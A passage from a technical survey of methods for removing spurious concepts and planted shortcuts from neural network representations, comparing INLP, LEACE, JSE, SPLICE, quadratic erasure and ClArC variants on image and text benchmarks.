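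Stopping early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the artificial sentences, task accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, INLP had made a clean classifier use sentence length, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

These experiments also undermine the common practice of using a probe to check for a concept. When the representation did not contain the concept, a probe was about 50% accurate if the concept and the task were uncorrelated. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because it could use task features to predict the concept. A probe that beats chance therefore does not prove that the concept is still there. Kumar and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on the groups where the correlation does not hold. Their "spuriousness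 score" is the absolute value of 1 minus the ratio of the first accuracy to the second, so 60% against 80% gives 0.25.

All of this evidence comes from text, and the probes were trained on examples of both classes. Kumar and colleagues trained their clean comparison probe on examples with a single task label, which is the same precaution as computing a CAV from one class. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against pooling the classes than against projection itself.

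### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal changes the feature extractor during training instead of projecting afterwards. While the network learns the task, a probe is trained to detect the concept from the network's representation, and the network is penalised when the probe succeeds. This is meant to produce a representation without the concept.

Kumar and colleagues show why a probe's failure to predict the concept is weak evidence that the concept has been removed. In their illustration, the network must compress a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. It can use profession alone or a slanted combination of the two. Both give 100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender, so the probe's accuracy can't be used to tell them apart. The slanted combination has the larger margin for profession, so training selects it, and the final classifier uses gender. They also prove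 that, under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, the combined training objective favours a representation that keeps some of the concept.

Adversarial removal lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. On the artificial sentences, adversarial training produced a nonzero score even though ordinary training produced a score of zero. When adversarial removal started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, the score began to rise at the seventh iteration.

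### Estimating the concept and the task together

The main reply to this objection is joint subspace estimation (JSE), which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions. JSE estimates one subspace for the concept and another for the task, keeps the two at right angles, and removes only the concept subspace.

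The method trains two logistic regressions at once, one to predict the concept and one to predict the task. It minimises the sum of their losses while forcing their weights to be orthogonal (at right angles). A single pair of directions may not be enough, since the concept direction can still contain parts of the task that the task direction missed. JSE therefore runs two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of directions.
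2. Project out the task direction and fit a new pair, repeating until no task direction remains.
3. Keep the concept direction from the last fit, which is now orthogonal to every task direction found.
4. Remove that concept direction from the original representations and start again, until no concept direction remains.

JSE uses two statistical tests to decide whether a direction belongs to the concept. The direction must predict the concept better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the task. INLP applies only the first criterion, so it may remove a direction that is mainly useful for the task. JSE applies matching tests to task directions. Both tests weight the four groups so that the common ones do not determine the result alone. After removing the concept subspace, JSE trains a new linear head.

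Holstege and colleagues first tested JSE on simulated representations of 20 numbers each. One number determined the concept label and another the task label, with some randomness, and the other 18 were noise. They varied the correlation between these two numbers in the training data and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. At a training correlation of 0.5, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% with JSE, 80.8% with no removal, 64.6% with LEACE and 55.5% with INLP. At a correlation of 0.8, JSE still reached 81.4%.

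They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which they controlled how often the concept and task labels agreed. For MultiNLI, they used a BERT language model and added "!!" to some sentences as the spurious concept. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the strongest correlation they tested, which was 0.9 in the simulation and 90% label agreement in the other datasets.

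| Data | No removal | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 68.4% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 80.3% |
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds without correlation, all four scored between 87.3% and 87.6%, so the differences in the table come from how each method handles correlation. JSE also had the highest overall accuracy on the Waterbirds test images at 90% agreement (90.4%, compared with 86.7% for no removal and 78.5% for LEACE).

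### Why LEACE reverses the shortcut

On Waterbirds, LEACE did worse than no removal, and the classifier was, unusually, more accurate on birds shown against the background that was less common for them in training. It correctly classified 91.1% of landbirds on water but only 61.1% of those on land, and 95.4% of waterbirds on land but only 78.6% of those on water. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of features that Kumar and colleagues had described.

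A short calculation for the simulation shows how the reversal arises. Call the concept number a, the task number b and their correlation ρ. The concept label depends only on a, but b varies along with a, so the covariance of (a, b) with the concept label is proportional to (1, ρ). LEACE must remove this direction to make the concept linearly unpredictable across the whole dataset. A linear head can then use only a score that does not change along (1, ρ), and apart from the noise numbers, the only such score is a multiple of

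s = b − ρa

At ρ = 0.9, the head weights the concept almost as heavily as the task, but with the opposite sign. If a and b are both large, they nearly cancel. This matches the simulation, where LEACE scored about 53% in the two groups whose labels agreed and about 92% in the two whose labels differed.

JSE avoids the reversal because it can leave the concept predictable through the task. It also uses task labels to find the directions, whereas INLP and LEACE use only concept labels. The comparison does not show whether JSE would beat a simple difference of means computed within one class, which also uses task labels.

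### What JSE assumes

JSE assumes that the concept and the task each occupy a linear subspace and that the two subspaces are orthogonal. A trained network may not satisfy either condition. If it has merged the two features into one, no projection can separate them.

If the concept and task directions exist but are not orthogonal, an orthogonal projection that removes the concept also removes part of the task. Projecting out a concept direction at an angle φ to the task direction leaves a fraction sin φ of the task direction's length, which is 97% at 75 degrees but only 50% at 30 degrees. JSE requires the two directions to be orthogonal even when the network's are not. In a simulation with an angle of 75 degrees, it therefore removed a little of the task and left a little of the concept. It performed slightly worse than it did with orthogonal directions but still better than the other removal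 methods.

Holstege and colleagues argue that strict orthogonality may be unnecessary in large representations, because these have room for orthogonal parts of both subspaces that still predict their labels well. The image results support this. On MultiNLI, however, JSE was no better than the best existing removal methods, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning BERT had made the concepts overlap. Unlike INLP, JSE did not reduce task performance when they applied it to a clean BERT classifier.

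JSE did poorly at separating the concept direction from the task direction when there were few examples and a strong correlation. But INLP became worse with more data, probably because its probe could then learn more reliably to use the task feature to predict the concept.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

An oblique projection can also help protect the task. Any projection has a kernel, the directions it removes, and a range, the subspace that contains the edited representations. In an orthogonal projection the kernel determines the range, but in an oblique one the range can be chosen separately. LEACE uses the range that changes the representations least. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) choose the range to protect the task.

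Their method, SPLICE (the SPLINCE mentioned earlier), requires the matrix P to satisfy two conditions:

P cov(x, t) = 0

P cov(x, y) = cov(x, y)

Here t is the concept label and y is the task label. The first condition makes the concept linearly unpredictable, as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. SPLICE picks the matrix that changes the representations least while satisfying both conditions. A solution exists unless the concept and task covariances share a direction after whitening.

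This protects the task covariance, which LEACE can remove almost entirely. On biographies in which being a professor and being male agreed 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the task covariance's squared length. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as Mean Projection for a yes-or-no concept, kept 0.1%.

However, the choice of range makes no difference if one retrains a linear head without a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections with the same kernel then lead to identical predictions, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of edited representations into the other, so linear heads can compute the same scores from either set.

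In the JSE paper's simulation at ρ = 0.8, suppose that an existing head uses only the task number b. Its output becomes 0.61s after Mean Projection, s after LEACE and 2.78s after SPLICE, where s = b − 0.8a. These outputs differ only in scale. A retrained head can compensate by changing its weight, unless a penalty discourages large weights. A frozen head cannot, so its predictions may change if its cutoff is not zero. In all three cases, the concept keeps a reversed weight of −0.8 relative to the task, and preserving the covariance does not correct this.

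The experiments largely agree with the theorem. On the professor task, the gap between SPLICE and the other methods disappeared as the penalty approached zero. With a tuned penalty, SPLICE had better overall and worst-group accuracy when the correlation was strong. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions, accuracy with a frozen head was 81.1% for both SPLICE and LEACE, and 78.4% for SAL. After retraining, all three were within 0.2 points of one another.

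For concept suppression in images, the choice of range therefore matters mainly when the head stays frozen. Evidence on images is thin, because the paper's only image experiment edited the raw pixels of CelebA portraits and did not measure accuracy. When SPLICE removed smiling while preserving glasses, it visibly exaggerated the area around the eyes. It also exaggerated a feature it was meant to preserve in Llama 2 7B, where the effect of factual gender on the odds of "he" over "she" rose from 15.7 to 24.3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

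JSE and the method of Bareeva and colleagues have been criticised for giving up the guarantee that no linear predictor can recover the concept. Losing the guarantee is a drawback when hiding a sensitive attribute, but it may be an advantage when removing a shortcut, because in a biased dataset the guarantee forces the head to use the reversed concept.

### Information that is not linear

Linear removal equalises only the means, so a deep network may still recover the concept from variances, covariances, or more complicated patterns.

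In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested how much image networks benefit from information that linear erasure leaves behind. They linearly erased class information from the pixels of CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN, three datasets of small images, then trained networks on the edited images. The networks still learned something, so the erasure had not removed everything useful.

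They also tried quadratic erasure, which aims to equalise both the means and the covariances of the classes. They prove that equal means and covariances prevent any quadratic predictor from beating a constant guess under a convex loss, which extends the result in *LEACE* from straight boundaries to curved ones. They tested three versions:

- QLEACE applies a different linear map to each class, so that all classes end up with the same mean and covariance. Among the maps that achieve this, it uses those that change the images least.
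- ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then removes the directions along which the covariances of the classes differ most. It treats every image alike but leaves some quadratic information in place.
- The gradient-based version adjusts the images themselves, step by step, until their class means and covariances nearly match.

The table shows how hard CIFAR-10 was to learn after each edit, with every pixel value rescaled to a common mean and variance beforehand. The measure is the area under the learning curve, which plots error on new images against number of training images. Higher values mean slower learning.

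| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning but did not prevent it, so networks can learn classes whose mean images are identical. Making the networks wider or deeper changed LEACE's effect little. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the increase in this table is within the margin of error.

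QLEACE worked as intended on the simple perceptron but made the task much easier for ConvNeXt, which Quirke and Belrose call "backfiring". For about 16 passes through the data, ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly than after any other edit. Their error then fell sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. QLEACE also backfired for small perceptrons on CIFARNet.

This happens because QLEACE transforms each class differently, which leaves a new trace of the class. Suppose a pixel ranges from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 in two equally common classes, but its standard deviation is 0.3 in class A and 0.15 in class B. QLEACE gives both a standard deviation of 0.225, which shrinks the range of class A to 0.125 to 0.875 and stretches that of class B to −0.25 to 1.25. The means and variances now match, but any value above 0.875 must come from class B.

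The other two versions avoid this trace because neither applies a separate map to each class, but they were also unreliable. ALF-QLEACE often slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it begins with LEACE. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing the directions of highest variance works like data augmentation, which varies training images to help a network learn. They conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable, while LEACE consistently makes a feature harder to learn.

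Their experiment is a harsher test than most concept suppression undergoes, because they edited the pixels and trained whole networks on the result. Suppression usually edits a late layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Quadratic erasure would help little just before a linear head, which cannot use differences in variance.

Quadratic erasure is also awkward to use in a working classifier. QLEACE applies a different map depending on whether an image contains the spurious concept, so it needs that label for every new image. The gradient-based version produces edited images but no rule for editing new ones. Only ALF-QLEACE yields a fixed projection that works on unlabelled images, but it does not remove all the quadratic information.

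## Tests with shortcuts that researchers planted

A researcher who plants a shortcut knows which images contain it and can add it to any test image to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers can therefore check whether suppression fails in image classifiers in the ways described above. In every removal experiment below, the method's developers chose the shortcut, the dataset and the methods it was compared with.

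### Coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. In 2020, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training images of one digit and left all other images unchanged. They did this for each of the ten digits in turn, with a different colour each time, and trained a small convolutional network on each version.

They then used two test sets. The realistic one matched the training data, with colour in 20% of the chosen digit's images. In the other, every image of every digit had the colour. All the networks were about 99% accurate on the realistic set. On the fully coloured set, some lost little accuracy, while others fell to about 10%, the score of a network that gives the same answer for every image. This problem was almost undetectable on the realistic set, where accuracy was only about 0.02 percentage points higher than on white digits.

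In a companion experiment with the same design, networks scored below 30% on coloured images when the colour marked the digit 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9. When it marked 2 or 4, the network had barely learned the colour, if at all. Because a classifier does not always use a planted shortcut, researchers must confirm that it does before they test a method for removing it.

Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), the companion method to P-ClArC, adds the concept to training images of all classes and retrains the later layers. The images keep their true labels, and the earlier layers stay frozen because retraining them could move the concept's direction. The method does not need an estimated direction if the concept can be added directly to the images. Anders and colleagues note that adding a concept is often easier than removing it, because an opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels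 underneath.

On MNIST, the researchers coloured 20% of the images of each digit and continued training. All the networks were then nearly as accurate on the fully coloured set as on the realistic one, so they could unlearn the shortcut once colour no longer predicted the digit. But the experiment did not test how well A-ClArC works with an estimated direction, because the networks trained on images that were actually coloured.

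P-ClArC, which projects out the concept without retraining, gave more mixed results. Here the researchers did estimate a CAV for each colour, either from the pixels or from the output of the first convolutional layer. Averaged over the ten colours, the corrected network beat the uncorrected one when half or all of the test images had the colour. Its accuracy still fell as more test images had the colour, and varied widely between colours.

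Anders and colleagues suspect that a CAV computed from one digit does not carry over well to the others. At the pixel level, this is because turning a white zero blue removes red and green only from its strokes, so the change has the shape of a zero. Projecting out that shape has little effect on the parts of a blue seven that lie outside it. Taking the examples from one class avoids mixing the concept with class features, but the resulting direction may suit only that class.

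As a check, they also projected out random vectors. This lowered accuracy sharply, and they concluded that the CAVs did capture the colours. The size of this drop is puzzling, because projecting out a random direction should change almost nothing. A coloured MNIST image has 2,352 numbers, so a direction chosen uniformly at random accounts on average for only 1/2,352 of the image's squared distance from the reference point. The random vectors were probably unusual in some way, which makes the check less convincing.

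In another test, researchers added the CAV to the representations instead of colouring the images, and P-ClArC again beat the uncorrected network. This is weak evidence, because the projection removes anything along the CAV, whether or not the CAV represents colour.

### Birds with a green box

In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues built two datasets with FunnyBirds, a program that renders artificial birds from five parts, such as a beak and eyes, and places them in scenes with background objects.

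One test used two classes of 5,000 bird images each. The researchers added a green box to 33% of the class-0 training images and relabeled them as class 1. A planted feature paired with false labels is called a backdoor. Here, it trains the network to predict class 1 whenever the box appears, whatever else the image shows.

The other dataset had ten classes of 1,000 birds each and used ordinary shortcuts with correct labels. Half of the class-0 images contained between one and ten special background objects, which never appeared in other classes. To make the network more likely to use these objects as cues, the researchers made the birds in classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks. They also distributed the total number of background objects equally across images so that the network could not use the count as a cue.

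Anders and colleagues showed that backdoors and ordinary shortcuts affect a network differently. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For the ordinary shortcut, they added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to 25% of the aeroplane images, and for the backdoor, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. They then looked for the patched images by searching for outliers along the direction in which the representations of images labelled "aeroplane" varied most. The outlier score separated the relabelled images perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but did hardly better than chance on the correctly labelled ones.

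When a frog image is given a patch and relabelled as an aeroplane, the patch is all it has in common with real aeroplanes, so the network must rely on the patch alone. In a patched image of a real aeroplane, the network can also use the wings. Natural shortcuts are usually one cue among several, as in the second case, so a method that works against a backdoor won't necessarily work against them.

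### How well CAVs match the true direction

Researchers can measure a CAV's error for a planted concept. They run the same picture through the network with and without the concept, and the difference between the two representations is the concept's true effect on that picture. They usually compare the CAV with this difference using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

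Bareeva and colleagues compared CAVs from generated pairs of images that differed only in the concept with CAVs from ordinary examples in the dataset. The table gives the average cosine similarity in ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The reflections are bright spots of light in photographs of skin lesions.

| Concept | Examples | Pattern-based CAV | Filter-based CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (FunnyBirds) | Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
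| Green box (FunnyBirds) | Ordinary images | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection (skin lesions) | Generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection (skin lesions) | Ordinary images | 0.469 | 0.328 |

A cosine of 0.824 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and 0.101 to about 84 degrees. So the filter-based CAV for the green box was almost perpendicular to the box's true effect, even though the linear classifier behind it was trained on the cleanest possible examples.

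The pattern-based CAV scores high partly because, with generated pairs, it is the average of the same kind of differences that the test compares it with. Its score therefore mainly measures how consistent the concept's effect is across pictures. Even with a well-chosen direction, the effect of a green box varied, and the effect of a reflection varied more.

Ordinary examples are more practical, because a generator of clean pairs is rarely available, but the pattern-based CAV did not always do better with them. In EfficientNet-B0, another common image network, the filter-based CAV was closer to the true effect for all three skin-image concepts that the researchers tested. For plasters, the filter-based CAV scored 0.080 and the pattern-based one −0.077, so neither was of much use.

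Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, had made similar measurements with other planted concepts. They compared each CAV with the average change over all pictures, which removes the variation between them. In VGG-16, pattern-based CAVs scored above 0.9, while CAVs from SVMs and three kinds of regression scored below 0.6. They also made heatmaps of the parts of each picture that moved its representation along the CAV. For the planted concepts, all the CAVs they mapped gave sensible-looking heatmaps, even those that pointed in the wrong direction. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is therefore poor evidence that projecting out the CAV will remove it.

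### How far concepts overlap

P-ClArC assumes that clean images barely vary along the concept direction. Bareeva and colleagues checked this with 500 randomly chosen clean images per dataset and found considerable variation in both. On FunnyBirds, class-1 birds without the green box still scored high along the green-box direction. The network had learned to associate the box with class 1, and it represented the two similarly. Among the clean skin images, lesions with pale skin or white patches scored high along the reflection direction, and such patches may matter for diagnosis.

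They also measured how much the ten background objects overlapped with the ten bird classes in EfficientNet-B0, using the cosine between each object's CAV and each class's mean direction. The cosines ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, and 36 of the 100 had an absolute value above 0.5. One object's CAV had a cosine of 0.90 with the mean direction of class 2, even though the object never appeared in that class. Projecting out this CAV removes most of what distinguishes class 2 from the other classes.

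This overlap may be worse than in ordinary classifiers. The dataset has only ten classes, four of them nearly identical, and training strongly pushed the network to associate the objects with a class. But the skin-image result shows that overlap also occurs with concepts nobody planted.

### Projecting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues responded to this overlap by proposing reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), which applies no correction to most images. It runs the classifier once as usual and then checks a condition for each known concept. If any conditions hold, it projects out the directions of the corresponding concepts and runs the head again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction.

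The researchers tested two conditions, separately and combined. The class condition holds if the classifier predicts a class that the concept is known to make it more likely to predict. The artifact condition holds if a separate linear SVM detects the concept in the representation. These detectors were 88.6% to 100% accurate on held-out images. The researchers also suggest having a human expert decide by inspecting heatmaps.

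The class condition is useful for concepts that are spurious for one class and valid for another. For example, stripes might be a shortcut for horses if many horse pictures show striped hurdles, but they are a valid cue for zebras. R-ClArC can suppress stripes when the classifier predicts "horse" and keep them when it predicts "zebra".

Applying the projection conditionally protects clean images but does not improve the projection. In the earlier example with a tilted CAV, the projection pushed a clean class-B image into class A. R-ClArC would leave that image unchanged if its detector did not wrongly flag it, or if R-ClArC used the class condition. It would still apply the tilted projection to the watermarked class-B image, which would remain misclassified as class A.

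The table shows the results on the green-box dataset. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with a green box.

| Network | No correction | Always project (P-ClArC) | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
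| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

ResNet-18's apparent success with the artifact condition has another explanation. The numbers imply that the test contained 33 images with a box, all of class-0 birds, and 167 clean images, 67 of them of class-0 birds. Since 67 out of 167 is 40.1%, P-ClArC seems to have made ResNet-18 answer "class 0" for every image. With the artifact condition, the network then answers "class 0" whenever it detects a box, which is correct for all 33 images but doesn't require it to use any features of the bird. A fair test would also have put green boxes next to class-1 birds.

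In VGG-16, P-ClArC had the opposite effect. Its clean accuracy of 59.9% equals the share of class-1 birds, and it misclassified every image with a box. The class condition, which applied the projection only to images already classified as class 1, therefore changed no predictions. For both VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the best version of R-ClArC matched the uncorrected network, so it avoided the damage but did not remove the backdoor.

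Projecting out all ten background objects from the other dataset did even more damage. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG-16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. With both conditions, clean accuracy was 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%, respectively. In EfficientNet-B0, however, accuracy on images with the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. These images all showed class-0 birds, so the corrected network almost never recognised that class when an object was present.

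This dataset can show whether suppression harms a classifier but little about whether it helps, because the objects always indicated the correct class. The only evidence of improvement comes from heatmaps. In ResNet-18, the share of the heatmap that fell on the objects dropped from 5.2% to 3.8%.

### Reflections on skin lesions

ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, provides a more realistic test. Bareeva and colleagues worked with three features that occur naturally in the photographs. Plasters are common with moles, reflections are common with a harmless growth called benign keratosis, and skin markings are common with both. The researchers trained on the original photographs, then pasted reflections onto every test image. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with a pasted reflection.

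| Network | No correction | Always project (P-ClArC) | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

These results are better evidence for R-ClArC. With the class condition, it raised accuracy on images with reflections by 8 to 28 points. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in VGG-16 and 6.7 points in EfficientNet-B0, and made no difference in ResNet-18. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points, and in two of the three networks it was also less accurate on images with reflections than no correction.

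VGG-16 is the exception, where P-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with reflections. Much of this lead may come from favouring common diagnoses, since P-ClArC's F1 score was 24.3%, compared with 32.1% for the class condition. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases, and here it gives each class equal weight.

The artifact condition had little effect in VGG-16 and made ResNet-18 slightly worse than it was without correction. Bareeva and colleagues point out that a condition can fail to trigger when it should. This seems to have happened often in VGG-16, because 38.6% of the heatmap still fell on the reflections, compared with 21.1% under P-ClArC. The detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out examples from the original dataset, so it was apparently less accurate on pasted ones.

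### Penalising reliance on the concept

Right reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, retrains the head so that it stops responding to the concept direction. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_class + λ(g · v)²

Here L_class is the classification loss, v is the CAV, and g is the gradient of the head's output with respect to the representation. The gradient lists how much the output changes when each number in the representation increases slightly. The product g · v therefore measures how much the output changes for a small step along the concept direction, and squaring it penalises increases and decreases alike. λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in A-ClArC, the layers that produce the representation stay frozen.

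For a linear head, g is the weight vector w, so a strong penalty makes w perpendicular to v. P-ClArC achieves the same by subtracting the part of w along v, but RR-ClArC can also adjust the remaining weights to suit the task.

The worked example with the tilted CAV, v = (0.6, 0.8), shows why that helps. P-ClArC changed the weights from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), which put all four images in class A. Retraining can find the weights (0.8, −0.6), which are also at right angles to v. With a constant of 0.6, they give the clean and watermarked class-A images scores of 1.4 and 0.2, and the class-B images −0.2 and −1.4, so they classify all four correctly. The watermark still affects the score, but it now counts against class A.

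The penalty is computed from a single number, but a classifier has one output per class. Adding up the outputs can hide a concept's effect, because the concept may raise one class's score as much as it lowers another's. RR-ClArC therefore gives each output a random plus or minus sign, drawn again for each image, before adding them up. It can also penalise the output of only one class, so the concept can still affect the scores of other classes.

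Dreyer and colleagues planted a different concept in each of three datasets:

- In Bone Age, 12,611 X-rays of children's hands sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
- In ISIC2019, they hid a text message in the last two or three binary digits of the pixel values, in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images. The change is hardly visible to the eye.
- In ImageNet, they put a timestamp, like those that digital cameras add, on half of the pictures of tench, a kind of fish.

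The ImageNet test uses a version of the dataset with a planted shortcut, so it does not test shortcuts that occur in ImageNet naturally. The researchers also made the networks more sensitive to the timestamp by adding it to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelling them as tench. That is about 1,100 images, roughly twice the number of timestamped pictures of actual tench if that class is of average size, so the timestamp was largely a backdoor.

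The comparison included A-ClArC, P-ClArC and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method that works on the input. RRR needs a mask marking the unwanted pixels in each image and penalises the network for being sensitive to them. All the networks, including the uncorrected ones, trained for ten more passes through the data. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the planted concept.

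| Dataset and network | No correction | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC2019, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
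| ISIC2019, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |

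Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy on images with the concept was 49.4% without correction, 54.2% with RRR, 55.6% with P-ClArC, 62.4% with A-ClArC and 69.3% with RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC was best or tied for best in every row. On ImageNet, though, its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.9 points, and each figure had a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

On clean images, RR-ClArC lost at most 0.2 points on ImageNet. It lost 1.9, 3.3 and 5.5 points in the three networks on ISIC2019, and 4.0 points in ResNet-18 on Bone Age. Dreyer and colleagues write that the method does not significantly hurt performance on clean images, which fits the ImageNet results but not these larger losses. They expect some loss when the concept overlaps with useful features. They also found that a stronger penalty helps only up to a point, after which accuracy falls on images with the concept as well.

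P-ClArC's results depended heavily on the network. It worked well in VGG-16 on all three datasets, but in EfficientNet-B0 it cut clean accuracy on ISIC2019 from 84.2% to 19.7%. P-ClArC also failed in VGG-16 in the green-box experiment, so using that network does not guarantee good results. Users therefore need to test P-ClArC on their own classifier and concept.

RRR was unlikely to work on Bone Age and ISIC2019. A change in brightness affects every pixel, so the mask covers the whole image, including the bones. RRR was more useful against the timestamp, which occupies a small area, but it still did worse than the better CAV-based methods. It also slowed training more, adding about 73% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with about 20% for RR-ClArC.

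A fourth dataset, CelebA, contained a natural shortcut, because few blond people in the pictures wore collars. RR-ClArC again had the highest accuracy on pictures with collars in all three networks, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the clean test set from 96.6% to 92.0%.

Dreyer and colleagues also used the timestamp to test whether the corrections reduced accuracy on other classes. They picked the 20 ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, such as "digital clock", "web site" and "menu", for which printed characters can be a valid cue. In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images of these classes. RRR did not, and neither did RR-ClArC when it penalised only the "tench" output. When RR-ClArC penalised all outputs, it caused losses similar to those from A-ClArC and P-ClArC.

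In ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead raised accuracy on these classes. Projection adds some of the timestamp concept to images that have less of it than the reference point, which apparently helped the network recognise objects with writing on them.

### Measuring how much a classifier relies on a shortcut

Before removing a concept, someone must determine whether the classifier uses it. To test methods for checking this, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, planted a shortcut at different strengths. They discarded the 795 ISIC2019 images that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, then made ten versions of the dataset by inserting an artificial lens into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images. They trained a VGG-16 network on each version.

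The researchers measured each network's reliance on the lenses directly by testing it on images with the same share of lenses as its training data and again on images without lenses. The difference in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, rose from 0.2 points in the 10% network to 7.0 points in the 90% network. These figures understate the effect because they average over all the classes, while the lens appeared only in melanoma images. The 7.0-point difference means that the 90% network's accuracy on melanoma fell by roughly 60 points without the lenses.

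Common auditing methods ask whether a linear probe can detect a concept in a representation, or how the output changes along a CAV. Kumar and colleagues had shown that a probe can seem to detect an absent concept by using task features that go with it. Rane and colleagues propose a method called ICON that considers all known concepts together, along with the class labels. It asks what share of the variance in a layer's representation each one explains:

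1. Find a weighted combination of the concepts and labels, and a weighted combination of the numbers in the representation, that have the highest possible covariance. Subtract what this pair explains and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
2. Within each pair, consider the concepts and labels one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Credit each only with the variance that the earlier ones have not already explained.
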